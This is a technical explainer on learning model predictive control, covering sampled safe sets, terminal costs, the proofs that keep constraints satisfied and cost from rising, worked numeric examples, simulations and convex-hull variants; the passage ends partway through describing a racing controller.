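# Safe sets in learning-based predictive control: how visited states bound cost and risk, and when the guarantee holds

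## Predictive control, invariant sets and learning on the job

Learning model predictive control (LMPC) controls a machine that repeats the same task, such as a race car driving laps. The controller plans a short way ahead, using recordings of earlier successful runs to decide where a plan may end and to estimate the cost of the rest of the task. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) presented the method in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* and proved that, if the machine behaves exactly as its model predicts, the controller never breaks a constraint and no run has a higher cost than the one before it.

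A controller is a program that reads measurements from a system and picks the next action, often many times a second. In most machines, an engineer fixes the rule for picking actions beforehand. A controller that learns in use revises this rule as it collects data, for instance after every lap of a track. The engineer then doesn't need to know the fastest way round in advance, but each revised rule runs for the first time on real hardware.

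The guarantee on constraints matters because a car that leaves the track on its fourth lap may hurt someone, and it supplies no data for a fifth. The guarantee on cost matters because without it any revision to the controller could make performance worse, and an operator who already has a decent lap would do well to switch the learning off. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Model Predictive Control*, Rosolia (2019) observes that the most common approach is to re-estimate the system's model from data and update the controller accordingly. Such methods came with guarantees for the constraints, but nobody had analysed how they affected performance from run to run.

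### States, actions and costs

The *state* $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In one of Rosolia and Borrelli's examples, a simplified car, it holds two coordinates and a speed. The *action* $u$ is what the controller can set, here the heading and the acceleration. A *dynamics model* $f$ predicts the next state from the present state and action:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

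*Constraints* require the state $x_t$ to lie in a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed states and the action $u_t$ to lie in a set $\mathcal{U}$ of allowed actions. The example car must stay outside an ellipse that represents an obstacle, and its acceleration must stay between −1 and 1.

The *stage cost* $h(x,u)$ is the charge for a single step. It is zero once the system rests at its goal and positive everywhere else. The example car pays 1 for every step on which it has not yet arrived, so its total is simply its travel time. The *cost-to-go* from time $t$ is the sum of all charges still to come. An *iteration* is one complete execution of the task, always from the same starting state $x_S$, and the *iteration cost* is the cost-to-go at its very beginning. For iteration $j$,

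$$J^{j}_{0\to\infty}(x_S) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} h(x^j_t, u^j_t).$$

The infinite sum is a convenience. Real laps end, but the cost is zero once the system has reached its goal, so the extra terms don't change the total.

Ideally, one would compute the lowest-cost sequence of permissible actions before the start and then carry it out. According to Rosolia, this seldom works, both because a long task makes the optimisation too hard and because small model errors add up over the steps until the plan no longer fits the actual system.

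### One cycle of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) deals with both difficulties by planning briefly and often. One cycle goes like this:

1. The controller measures the current state.
2. It searches for $N$ actions $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ that minimise $\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} h(x_k,u_k) + Q(x_N)$, where the predicted states follow the dynamics model, every state and action satisfies the constraints, and the last state $x_N$ lies in a chosen set $\mathcal{X}_N$.
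3. It applies the first action, $u_0$, and none of the others.
4. At the next time step it measures again and plans afresh.

The number $N$ is the *planning horizon*. $Q$ is the *terminal cost*, an estimate of the cost incurred after the plan ends, and $\mathcal{X}_N$ is the *terminal set*. The simplest controllers use neither $Q$ nor $\mathcal{X}_N$. The states in a plan are predictions, and the system may never visit $x_N$, because each new cycle replaces the old plan. A planning problem is *feasible* if at least one sequence of actions meets all its constraints.

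### A car approaching a wall

In a simple example, a car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the distance to the wall, $d$ metres, and its speed, $v$ metres per second. A step lasts one second, in which the car first covers $v$ metres and then changes its speed by at most 5 m/s. The constraints are $d \ge 0$ and $0 \le v \le 20$. The stage cost falls as speed rises, so the fastest plan has the lowest cost. From 20 m/s, a full stop takes 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 metres.

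Suppose the controller plans two steps ahead and has no terminal set. The car comes up to the wall at 20 m/s:

| Distance to the wall | Does a permissible two-step plan exist? | Can the car still stop in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | yes | yes |
| 60 m | yes | yes |
| 40 m | yes | no |
| 20 m | no | no |

At 60 metres the controller holds the car's speed, since the predicted distances of 40 and 20 metres are both permissible. This is the fatal action, because at 40 metres the car can no longer stop in time. The planning problem is still feasible at that point (the predicted distances are 20 and 0 metres), so the software gives no warning. One second later, no feasible plan exists.

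Rosolia describes the same failure for a race car that accelerates toward a curve beyond its horizon, and shows it in a small simulation. The system has a position and a velocity, both of which must stay between −15 and 15, and the controller has to bring them to zero. With a horizon of $N = 3$, the controller steers the system to position 11.64 and velocity 11.64. The next position would be 23.28 whatever the action, which is outside the limit, so the controller can't plan any further. With $N = 4$, it finishes the task, but at a higher cost than necessary. Short horizons worsen cost as well as safety. For example, an agent looking for the shortest way out of a maze can take a wrong turn if the exit is further away than its plans reach.

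An alternative is to plan further ahead. In the wall example, five steps are enough, one at full speed and four to stop. At 40 m/s, the car would need nine. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, confirm that a sufficiently long horizon is safe, but add that the length needed is generally unknown and may require too much computation to be usable.

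### Control-invariant sets and the terminal constraint

The other remedy is to restrict where a plan may end. A set of permissible states is *control-invariant* if every state in it has an allowed action that leads to a state in the set. A system inside such a set can stay there forever. For the car, the states where the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance form a control-invariant set. If the driver brakes fully, both distances shrink by $v$ metres, so a car that had enough room to stop still does.

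The union of two control-invariant sets is also control invariant, because every state keeps the safe action it already had. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one. Kerrigan's *Robust constraint satisfaction* states that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if it starts inside an invariant set. From any state outside the largest set, the system will eventually violate a constraint whatever the controller does, even if it satisfies every constraint now. The car at 40 metres and 20 m/s is in such a state.

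MPC is safe if every plan must end in a control-invariant set. This requirement, the *terminal constraint*, guarantees *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step. The proof is short, and the rest of the subject relies on it.

Suppose the model is exact and the plan at time $t$ runs through the states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$, with $x_N$ in the control-invariant set $\mathcal{X}_N$. The controller applies $u_0$ and the system arrives at $x_1$. The remaining actions $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ still lead from there to $x_N$ without violating a constraint, and from $x_N$ some allowed action keeps the system in $\mathcal{X}_N$. Adding that action to the remaining ones gives a complete permissible plan for time $t+1$. The controller can use this plan if it doesn't find one with a lower objective value. The same argument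 applies at every later step.

With the stopping-distance set as the terminal set, a horizon of two is enough for the car. At 80 metres it may hold its speed. At 60 metres, holding would bring it to 40 metres at 20 m/s. Even with full braking after that, the plan would end 20 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 30 metres, so the terminal constraint rules the plan out. The car must instead slow to 17.5 m/s at once, then brake fully to stop exactly at the wall.

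Engineers sometimes soften the terminal constraint, so that a plan may end outside the set but with a heavy penalty added to its cost. The optimiser then returns a plan even when the strict problem has no solution. Lunardi and colleagues point out that this gives up the guarantee, since the state may leave the set and later violate a constraint.

### Why good sets are hard to come by

All this assumes that somebody has a control-invariant set to hand. The wall example has a formula for one, and most machines do not.

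One standard procedure grows a set backwards from a small control-invariant set, such as the goal at which the system can rest, by repeatedly adding every permissible state from which one action leads into the current set. According to *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017), a sequence of this kind converges from the inside to the largest control-invariant set. The difficult part is the backward step, which requires finding all states $x$ for which some action $u$ puts $f(x,u)$ inside the current set. When the dynamics are linear and the sets have flat faces, linear programming can compute this step, but according to the same paper it is "often prohibitively complex" in high dimension even then.

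Invariant sets are harder to compute when the dynamics are nonlinear. Even the simplified car is nonlinear, because its displacement depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) names two difficulties for such systems: the procedure may never terminate, and the sets that a nonlinear map produces are hard to compute. The largest set is also generally non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its states can pass outside it, and *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) warns that some methods are therefore overly conservative. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) describes exact computation of the largest set as an open problem for general nonlinear systems, and as unsolved even for linear systems when the constraints are non-convex,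 as they are when there is an obstacle in the middle of the road.

Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) still call exact computation of control-invariant sets for nonlinear systems "generally intractable" in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*. Numerical approximations exist, but an approximate set is usually not control-invariant, in which case the proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies.

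Some control-invariant sets are easy to find. Any state in which the system can stand still is one by itself, so a designer can always require each plan to end at rest. This requirement limits speed. If the car near the wall plans two steps ahead and must end each plan at zero, its speed after the first step can be at most 5 m/s, because it must then stop in one step of braking. It will keep to that speed even with a kilometre of open road ahead. A car already doing 20 m/s has no permissible plan, even where it has plenty of room to stop. The 2026 paper reports the same effect for robots, which move slowly because they must be able to reach zero velocity by the end of the horizon.

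### From tracking a reference to learning without one

The idea of improving a repeated task from its own history is older than LMPC. *Iterative learning control* appears in a US patent filed in 1967 and a Japanese article of 1978, and interest took off after a series of papers in 1984. Bristow, Tharayil and Alleyne (2006), in *A Learning-Based Method for High-Performance Tracking Control*, compare it to a basketball player practising free throws from a fixed spot. An ordinary controller repeats the same error on every trial. Iterative learning control records the error and corrects the next trial's actions with it, in the simplest case by the rule

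$$u_{j+1}(k) = u_j(k) + k_p\, e_j(k+1),$$

where $e_j$ is the gap between the desired and the actual output on trial $j$, and $k_p$ sets the size of the correction. The error comes from one step later because an action takes a step to show its effect. This works well against disturbances that recur on every trial and poorly against those that do not. It also presupposes that somebody has supplied the desired output, the *reference*. For a robot arm following a prescribed path that is no burden. For a race car, the best path and speed profile are precisely what nobody knows beforehand. Rosolia and Borrelli therefore dropped the reference and kept the repetition: their controller compares runs by cost, and is free to take a different path each time if the new one is cheaper.

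They describe the result as "non-decreasing performance", a phrase that is easy to misread. Performance here is the opposite of cost, so the claim is that the iteration cost never rises:

$$J^{j}_{0\to\infty}(x_S) \le J^{j-1}_{0\to\infty}(x_S).$$

The cost may stay the same from one iteration to the next. (One chapter of Rosolia's thesis opens by promising a "non-decreasing closed-loop cost", which is a slip; its introduction has the direction right.)

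This kind of learning needs one successful run to start from. Rosolia and Borrelli consider this a mild requirement in many applications, since a race car, for example, can always complete its first lap very slowly with a simple path-following controller. That lap also makes an invariant set easier to find, because the states the car visited on its way to the goal can serve as the terminal set.

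## How visited states become a safe set and a bound on cost

A completed lap proves that the car was able to finish from every state along it. If the car returns exactly to one of these states and the controller repeats the actions recorded from there, the car retraces the rest of the lap, provided it responds to each action as it did before.

Rosolia and Borrelli collect all such states in the *sampled safe set*. After iteration $j$ it is

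$$\mathcal{SS}^j = \bigcup_{i \in M^j} \{x^i_0,\, x^i_1,\, x^i_2, \dots\},$$

where $M^j$ lists the successful iterations up to $j$, those that brought the system to its goal $x_F$ within the constraints. The goal is a state in which the system stays put when the action is zero, so $f(x_F, 0) = x_F$.

The sampled safe set is control-invariant. Every state in it has a recorded action that leads to the next recorded state, which is also in the set. At the goal, the zero action keeps the system where it is. Building the set from recorded states avoids the backward step that makes invariant sets hard to compute, because the system has already carried out the motion that the computation would have to find.

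The drawback is that the set is small. It consists of isolated points from the much larger set of all states from which the system could reach the goal. Each successful iteration adds its states, and none are ever removed. A failed run adds no states, even though some of its early ones may have been safe.

### The terminal cost

The recordings also contain prices. For each stored state, the terminal cost is the lowest cost-to-go on record:

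$$Q^j(x) = \min_{(i,t)\,:\,x^i_t = x} J^i_{t\to\infty}(x) \ \text{ if } x \in \mathcal{SS}^j, \qquad Q^j(x) = +\infty \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

One computes the cost-to-go of each visited state by starting at the goal, where it is zero, and working backwards through the recorded run, adding one stage cost at a time. If two runs passed through exactly the same state, one keeps the lower cost-to-go.

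$Q^j(x)$ is a price that the system has actually paid, so it can't be lower than the best possible cost from $x$, though it may well be higher. It also has a property on which the proof about cost depends. Let $u$ be the action that the cheapest recording from $x$ took, and $x^+$ the state that followed. Then

$$Q^j(x) \ge h(x,u) + Q^j(x^+).$$

The total cost of the lowest-cost recorded trajectory from $x$ is $h(x,u)$ plus its cost from $x^+$ onwards. The relation is an inequality because another recorded trajectory may have reached the goal from $x^+$ at a lower cost.

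### The planning problem and the loop around it

At each time step of iteration $j$, the controller solves the usual MPC problem with these two ingredients in place. From the current state $x$, it computes

$$P^j(x) = \min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} h(x_k,u_k) + Q^{j-1}(x_N),$$

where the plan starts at $x_0 = x$, meets the usual conditions and ends in $\mathcal{SS}^{j-1}$. The number $P^j(x)$ is the *planned cost*. It covers the whole remaining task, with the first $N$ steps priced by the model and the rest by the recordings.

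The complete method is a loop:

1. Some simple controller completes the task once, at whatever cost. The computer stores every state and action.
2. The computer works out the cost-to-go of each stored state and so obtains $\mathcal{SS}^0$ and $Q^0$.
3. The system returns to its starting state $x_S$ and runs the task again, with the controller replanning at every step.
4. When the run has reached the goal, the computer adds its states and costs to the store, and the next iteration begins at step 3.

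The set and the terminal cost stay fixed during a lap, so the controller doesn't benefit from the states it visits on that lap until the next one.

### An example with whole numbers

Let positions be integers and let the goal be 0. A move changes the position by at most 3, each step that begins away from 0 costs 1, and plans are two steps long. Somebody has supplied a timid first run: 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It cost 8. The terminal costs are therefore

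| Stored position | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest recorded cost-to-go | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

From 9, a two-step plan can get as far as 3. That plan, 9, 6, 3, costs 2 for its own steps and 3 for the rest, so 5 in total. Ending at 4 would cost 6 and ending at 5 would cost 7. The controller moves to 6 and plans again:

| Current position | Cheapest plan | Paid so far | Planned cost | Sum |
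|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9, 6, 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6, 3, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The system actually moves through the states 9, 6, 3 and 0, at a cost of 3. This is the lowest possible cost, because the distance is 9 and each move covers at most 3.

Position 6 is not in the safe set because the first run jumped from 7 to 5. The controller may still go there, since only the end of a plan has to be a stored state. In his thesis, Rosolia says this freedom lets the controller explore, with the system leaving the recorded states but always having a complete route back to one of them.

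With one-step plans, the system loses this freedom. The plan ends at the next state, so the system can only move from one stored position to another. The run becomes 9, 7, 4, 1, 0 and costs 4. Every later iteration repeats this run because 6 never enters the set. The cost never rises, but it stays higher than necessary.

After the good run with two-step plans, the store holds a cost-to-go of 3 for position 9, 2 for position 6 and 1 for position 3. A single move would finish the task from position 2, but its stored cost-to-go remains 2 because the terminal cost improves only along routes the system actually takes.

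### Why a plan always exists

Rosolia and Borrelli's first theorem is that the planning problem has a solution at every step of every iteration. The proof adapts the shift-and-append argument for control-invariant terminal sets. An (E) marks each proof step that holds only if the model is exact.

Iteration $j$ starts at $x_S$, as every earlier run did, so the first $N$ actions of an earlier successful run form a candidate plan. In the model, these actions lead through the states recorded in that run (E). Those states satisfied the constraints, and the one reached after $N$ steps is in the safe set, so the candidate is permissible.

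Suppose that a plan exists at time $t$. The system arrives at $x_1$ as predicted (E), and the remaining actions still lead from there to $x_N$. Since $x_N$ is a stored state, the store also holds an action the system once took there and the state that followed. Repeating that action in the model leads to the same next state (E), which is also in the safe set, so the remaining actions followed by the stored action are a permissible plan for time $t+1$.

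The general argument assumed only that such an action exists, but here the controller can look it up. In the integer example, the plan 9, 6, 3 leaves 6, 3 after its first step, and the recorded move from 3 went to 2, so the fallback plan is 6, 3, 2. The optimiser found a better plan, but this permissible one was available if it had not.

The marked steps also show how the argument fails when the model is slightly wrong. If the system reaches a state near $x_1$ rather than $x_1$ itself, the remaining actions lead to a state near $x_N$. The data contain no action for that state, and the plan may already have violated a constraint.

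### Why the cost cannot rise

The second theorem bounds the cost of each iteration by that of the one before. Its proof places the planned cost at the start of the run between the two:

$$J^{j-1}_{0\to\infty}(x_S) \ \ge\ P^j(x_S) \ \ge\ J^{j}_{0\to\infty}(x_S).$$

The previous run's total cost is at least the planned cost. That total is the cost of the run's first $N$ steps plus the cost-to-go from $x^{j-1}_N$, which is at least $Q^{j-1}(x^{j-1}_N)$, the lowest cost-to-go recorded from that state. Those first $N$ steps are a permissible plan (E), so the total is at least the objective value of a plan the optimiser could choose, and therefore at least the value of the plan it does choose. In the example, the old opening 9, 8, 7 has the value 2 + 6 = 8, and the optimiser found a plan with value 5.

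That the planned cost is at least the realised cost follows from the fallback plan. Compared with the plan at time $t$, the fallback drops the charge for the step just taken, adds the charge for the stored action at the end, and replaces $Q^{j-1}(x_N)$ by the terminal cost of the state after it. By the inequality for $Q$, the last two changes together never increase the total. Hence, once the system has arrived where the plan predicted (E),

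$$P^j(x^j_{t+1}) \le P^j(x^j_t) - h(x^j_t,u^j_t).$$

In the example, the fallback 6, 3, 2 costs 4, which is the original 5 minus the 1 already paid. Applying the inequality over and over from the start gives

$$P^j(x_S) \ \ge\ \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} h(x^j_k,u^j_k) + P^j(x^j_t)$$

for every $t$. The planned cost is never negative, so the charges paid by any time $t$ add up to at most $P^j(x_S)$, and so does their infinite sum, the realised cost. For the integers, the whole chain reads 8 ≥ 5 ≥ 3.

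The middle term is useful in its own right because it is available before the system moves. An operator can solve the first planning problem while the car is still at the starting line and get an upper bound on the cost of the coming lap. During the lap, the cost accumulated so far plus the current planned cost gives an updated bound, which can only stay the same or fall, as in the "Sum" column above.

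In the first theorem, Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the goal is asymptotically stable, meaning that a state near the goal stays near it and converges to it. They derive this from the steady fall of the planned cost, assuming that the stage cost is continuous. A stage cost of 1 per step is not continuous, since it jumps to zero at the goal. The system still reaches the goal in finitely many steps, because the planned cost is a finite whole number that falls by at least 1 with each step before the system arrives.

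### Two simulations

Rosolia and Borrelli tried the method on two simulated systems whose models were exact.

One example was a regulator with a position and a velocity, both between −4 and 4, and a single action between −1 and 1 that changes the velocity. It started close to the position limit, at position −3.95 and velocity −0.05, and had to come to rest at zero. The stage cost was the sum of the squares of position, velocity and action, and the horizon was four steps. The first run used a fixed sequence of actions to bring the system near the goal, then switched to a standard feedback controller.

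The other was the simplified car, which started at rest and had to stop 54 units away after passing an elliptical obstacle with half-axes of 8 and 6. The first run came from a brute-force search.

| Iteration | Regulator: cost | Car: steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1960 | 39 |
| 1 | 49.9314 | 21 |
| 2 | 49.9166 | 18 |
| 3 | 49.9164 | 17 |
| 4 | 49.9164 | 16 |
| 5 | 49.9164 | 16 |

The first iteration produced 99.8% of the reduction in the regulator's cost. The cost then fell by smaller and smaller amounts until the ninth iteration, when the runs matched to within the tolerance. Rosolia and Borrelli also computed the exact optimum with a separate algorithm. Every state of the final run was within 0.0000162 of the corresponding state on the optimal run, and the two costs matched to within rounding. This is a strong check because the separate algorithm did not use the recorded runs.

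The check for the car was weaker. They gave the whole 16-step problem to a nonlinear solver, which returned the same run. But the solver had started from that run, so the result shows only that no small change would help. A quite different route could still be faster, but by at most one step. Starting and ending at rest with an acceleration of at most 1, the car can cover 49 units in 14 steps and 56 in 15, so it would need 15 steps to cover 54 units even without the obstacle.

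The final run also looks as one would expect of a fast one: the car accelerates up to the midpoint and brakes from there on. Rosolia later repeated the test with a horizon of six and a terminal set cut down to a few nearby stored states. The counts were 39, 19, 17 and 16, and then stayed at 16 up to the tenth iteration. (In a further test in the original paper, the controller also had to estimate the limit on acceleration while driving.)

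### When the final run is optimal

A cost that never rises and can't fall below zero must settle at some value. The hopping run 9, 7, 4, 1, 0 shows that this value need not be the lowest possible. Rosolia and Borrelli's third theorem gives conditions under which it is the lowest.

The theorem assumes that the runs themselves settle, so that from some point on the iterations approach a single final run $x^\infty_0, x^\infty_1, \dots$ It then concerns any stretch of this run, from $x^\infty_t$ to $x^\infty_{t+T}$. Under the conditions, no other permissible route gets from the one state to the other in $T$ steps at a lower cost, however long the stretch. There are three conditions:

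- The horizon $N$ is greater than 1.
- The full control problem is strictly convex. If one blends two different permissible runs, the blend must also be permissible and must cost less than the corresponding average of their costs. An obstacle violates this, because a blend of passing on the left and passing on the right goes through the middle.
- Each state of the final run has some room around it. The system must be able to reach $x^\infty_{k+1}$ in one step from every state close to $x^\infty_k$, and to reach every state close to $x^\infty_{k+1}$ in one step from $x^\infty_k$. Formally, $x^\infty_k$ lies in the interior of the set of possible predecessors of $x^\infty_{k+1}$, and $x^\infty_{k+1}$ in the interior of the set of possible successors of $x^\infty_k$.

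The proof extends optimality from short stretches to long ones. Once the runs have settled, the controller reproduces the final run at every step, so each stretch of $N$ steps is optimal between its two end states. Suppose, for contradiction, that some stretch of $N+1$ steps had a better alternative. The room around each state makes it permissible to shift any one intermediate state of the final run slightly towards this alternative. With $N > 1$, each single shift falls inside some stretch of $N$ steps with fixed ends, and because that stretch was optimal, the shift must raise the cost. By convexity, the average of all these shifted runs also has a higher cost than the final run. But this average is a small step from the final run towards the lower-cost alternative, so by convexity it must have a lower cost. This contradiction proves optimality for $N+1$ steps, and the argument repeats for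 $N+2$ and so on.

When the problem is not convex, only a local result is available. Rosolia and Borrelli remark that if all local optima are strict, one could modify the proof to show that the final run is locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it. They do not give the modified proof. A controller whose first run passed an obstacle on the slower side may therefore keep refining that route.

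Rosolia, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties of the Iterative Learning Model Predictive Controller*, point out that the condition about room fails whenever any action is at its limit, and that it requires one-step reachable sets of full dimension. The regulator has two state variables and one action, so the states it can reach in one step form a line segment, which has no interior in the plane. The car has three state variables and two actions and fails in the same way. Neither simulation in the original paper meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not explain the regulator's measured agreement with the exact optimum.

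For linear systems with quadratic costs, Rosolia and colleagues replace this condition with one that a user can check. It concerns every stretch of $N-1$ steps of the final run from the second state on. One writes down, as the rows of a matrix, the equations for the dynamics and the two fixed ends, together with every limit that the run touches. The condition holds if the rows are linearly independent. In that case each iteration either lowers the cost strictly or has already reached the optimum of the full, infinite problem. (They prove this for a version of the controller that fills in the space between the stored states.)

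The example is again a system with a position and a velocity, this time starting at position −14 and velocity 2. With actions limited to between −2 and 2, a horizon of three reached the optimum. With the tighter limit of 1.5, a horizon of three got stuck at a worse run, while a horizon of four again found the optimum. The shorter horizon failed because the rows of the matrix weren't independent. A stretch of two steps has six unknowns (two states of two numbers each, and two actions), so each row has six entries. The dynamics and fixed ends already supply six rows, and an action at its limit adds a seventh, but at most six such rows can be independent. The stuck run was only slightly worse than the optimum because it was optimal from its third state onwards.

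A user therefore can't conclude that the controller has found the best run just because the cost has leveled off. For a linear system, it makes sense to compute the rank of the matrix and lengthen the horizon if the rank condition fails.

### Choosing among stored points

The terminal constraint requires the optimiser to pick one point from a list, which makes the planning problem *mixed-integer*, meaning it has both discrete and continuous variables. Such problems take a lot of computation to solve even when the dynamics are linear, and the list keeps growing, from 62 points at the first iteration to 182 at the ninth in the regulator example.

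Rosolia and Borrelli use the cost inequalities to shorten the list. A plan that ends at $x$ costs at least $Q^{j-1}(x)$, and the best plan now can't cost more than the best plan one step ago. The controller can therefore skip every stored state whose terminal cost exceeds the previous planned cost. In the integer example, this removes 9, 8 and 7 after the first move. For each remaining state, the controller solves a separate problem with the plan fixed to end there, possibly in parallel, and keeps the lowest-cost solution. The theorems still hold. For linear systems with convex costs and constraints, Rosolia and Borrelli also have a version that lets plans end between the stored points and keeps the guarantees.

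The controller in *Iterative Learning Economic Model Predictive Control* (Long, Xie and Liu, 2018) stores only the latest run instead of the list. It has no terminal cost and requires the plan made at time $t$ to end exactly where that run was at time $t+N$. The shift-and-append proof still holds, and each planning problem is no harder than in ordinary MPC. Because there is no terminal cost, the method also covers tasks whose total cost is infinite, such as running a chemical plant indefinitely. For these tasks, the paper proves that the average cost per step does not get worse.

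The simplification prevents a plan from getting ahead of the earlier run's schedule. In the integer example, LMPC's first plan ends at 3, which the first run reached only at its fifth step. Under the simplification by Long and colleagues, the plan would have to end at 7, where the first run was at its second step.

### What the theorems assume

The guarantees on constraints and cost rest on the following assumptions.

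- The dynamics model is exact and no disturbance acts on the system. Every step marked (E) relies on this. Rosolia and Borrelli write that in the presence of disturbances "all the guarantees are lost", as with any MPC scheme designed for a deterministic system.
- The dynamics do not change, either during a run or between runs. On worn tyres, a recorded action no longer leads to the recorded next state, and the old laps stop being evidence. Scianca, Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Periodic Repetitive Tasks*, allow dynamics, constraints and stage cost that vary periodically, with a terminal set and terminal cost that vary in step.
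- The controller measures the full state without error. If something that affects the motion is missing from the measurements, such as the temperature of the tyres, two different situations look like the same stored state.
- Every iteration starts from the same state and has the same goal, constraints and stage cost. Without the common start, the opening of an old run is not a candidate for the first plan. A new track would require a new first run, and *Task Decomposition for Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control* (2019) seeks to construct one from data on earlier tasks.
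- The constraints given to the controller are complete. The recordings vouch only for states that the system has visited, and plans routinely lead through others. In the integer example, nothing but the list of constraints implies that position 6 is safe. If there were a hole at 6 that nobody had listed, the controller would drive into it on its first move.
- One successful run exists at the outset. This requirement has lasted: *SIT-LMPC* (2026), a recent controller that still builds on the sampled safe set, also assumes a non-empty initial set, which may come from safe human demonstrations or from safe controllers with low performance.
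- The optimiser finds the cheapest plan. For the guarantees on constraints and cost, less is enough. The proofs still work if the optimiser never returns a plan that costs more than the fallback or, at the start of a run, more than the opening of the previous run. A solver that starts from these plans and accepts only improvements meets this requirement even if it misses the true minimum. The theorem on optimality does need the true minimum.

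## Convex and local safe sets, and what they give up

LMPC is slow to compute because every plan has to end exactly on a stored state. One can write this choice with a weight $\lambda_i$ for each stored state $z_i$, whose recorded cost-to-go is $J_i$:

$$x_N = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i, \qquad \text{terminal cost} = \sum_i \lambda_i J_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

One weight is 1 and all the others are 0, which is what makes the problem mixed-integer.

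For linear systems, Rosolia and Borrelli let the weights take any value from 0 to 1. A plan may then end anywhere in the *convex hull* of the stored states, the smallest convex set that contains them all. In the plane, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The terminal cost becomes

$$\bar Q^j(x) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \ \sum_i \lambda_i J_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i z_i = x, \ \ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

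which is the lowest average of recorded costs over all ways of blending stored states into $x$. The optimiser picks the weights together with the actions, and no yes-or-no choice remains. With a quadratic stage cost and linear constraints, planning becomes a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

On the regulator with limits of −4 and 4, this version took 40 seconds of computing to reach its final run, compared with two hours for the list version. With a horizon of four steps, the final run was again almost identical to the exact optimum.

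The results were worse with a horizon of two. After 44 iterations, some states were still 0.26 away from the optimal run, and the cost was 0.13% above the optimum. Rosolia and Borrelli count this as convergence to the optimum, but the rank condition for optimality can't hold, because a one-step stretch has three unknowns (two for the state and one for the action), while the dynamics and the fixed end already impose four equations.

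### Why the hull stays invariant

Let $x$ be a blend of stored states $z_i$ with weights $\lambda_i$. At each $z_i$ the system once took an action $u_i$ and moved to a stored state $z_i^+$. The controller can blend these actions with the same weights, $\bar u = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$. If the set of allowed actions is convex, $\bar u$ is allowed. If the dynamics are linear, $f(x,u) = Ax + Bu$, the next state is

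$$Ax + B\bar u = \sum_i \lambda_i (A z_i + B u_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i^+.$$

The next state is a blend of stored states, so it stays in the hull. If the set of allowed states is also convex, the whole hull satisfies the constraints and is control-invariant.

In the regulator, for instance, the velocity adds to the position and the action adds to the velocity. Suppose the store holds these two steps:

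| | Position, velocity | Action | Next position, velocity | Stage cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stored state | −4, 2 | 0 | −2, 2 | 20 |
| Second stored state | −2, 0 | 1 | −2, 1 | 5 |
| Blend in equal parts | −3, 1 | 0.5 | −2, 1.5 | 10.25 |

The blended action leads exactly to the midpoint of the two recorded next states. It also costs less than the average of the two recorded charges, 12.5, because the stage cost is convex. For any convex stage cost, the same comparison gives

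$$\bar Q^j(x) \ge h(x,\bar u) + \bar Q^j(x^+),$$

where $x^+$ is the state after the blended action. This is the inequality on which the proof about cost rested, so both guarantees carry over to the hull. They still require an exact model.

### Two safe routes with an unsafe average

The argument fails if the constraints aren't convex. *MM-LMPC* (Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2025) simulates the simplified car driving from (0, 0) to (54, 0) with an elliptical obstacle centred at (27, 6). Halfway along, the obstacle spans −5 to 17 in the second coordinate. Suppose one recorded run passes above it through (27, 18) and another below it through (27, −6), both at the same speed. Both states are safe, but their average is at (27, 6), the centre of the obstacle.

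The proof still fails if the obstacle is cut out of the convex hull. The remaining set contains convex combinations of visited states that lie just in front of the obstacle, where a vehicle that can't turn on the spot may be unable to avoid it.

The argument also fails when the dynamics are nonlinear, even on an empty field. Suppose the car was once at (0, 1) and once at (0, −1), both times at speed 2, and steered 60 degrees outwards, so that it moved forward by 1 each time. The average of the two starting states is (0, 0) at speed 2, and the average of the two next positions is (1, 0). But at speed 2 the car covers a distance of 2 in one step whatever its heading, so it can't get from the first average to the second. The hull may contain another state it can reach, but the recordings don't guarantee this.

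### The racing controller

A real race car has nonlinear dynamics, and a controller that runs ten times a second can't search a long list of stored states. *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) therefore uses the convex hull of only a few stored states near where the plan will end. A linear model is roughly right over such a short piece of track.

The state has six numbers: forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turning, angle to the centreline, distance travelled along the centreline, and sideways offset from it. In these coordinates, a track of constant width has convex limits even where it bends, since the offset simply has to stay between two numbers. The actions are steering and acceleration. At each time step, the controller goes through four stages:

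1. It estimates where the new plan will end. The previous plan ended at a blend of stored states. The estimate is the same blend of the states that followed them.
2. From each of the last two laps, it takes the 20 stored states nearest to this estimate, measured only by distance along the track. Their hull is the terminal set, and the blended time to the finish line is the terminal cost.
3. It builds a model for each step of the plan. Geometry determines how the position follows from the speeds. For the speeds themselves, the controller fits a linear formula with a constant term (an *affine* model) to the 80 most similar moments in the recordings and gives closer matches more weight.
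4. It solves a quadratic program over 12 steps and applies the first action.

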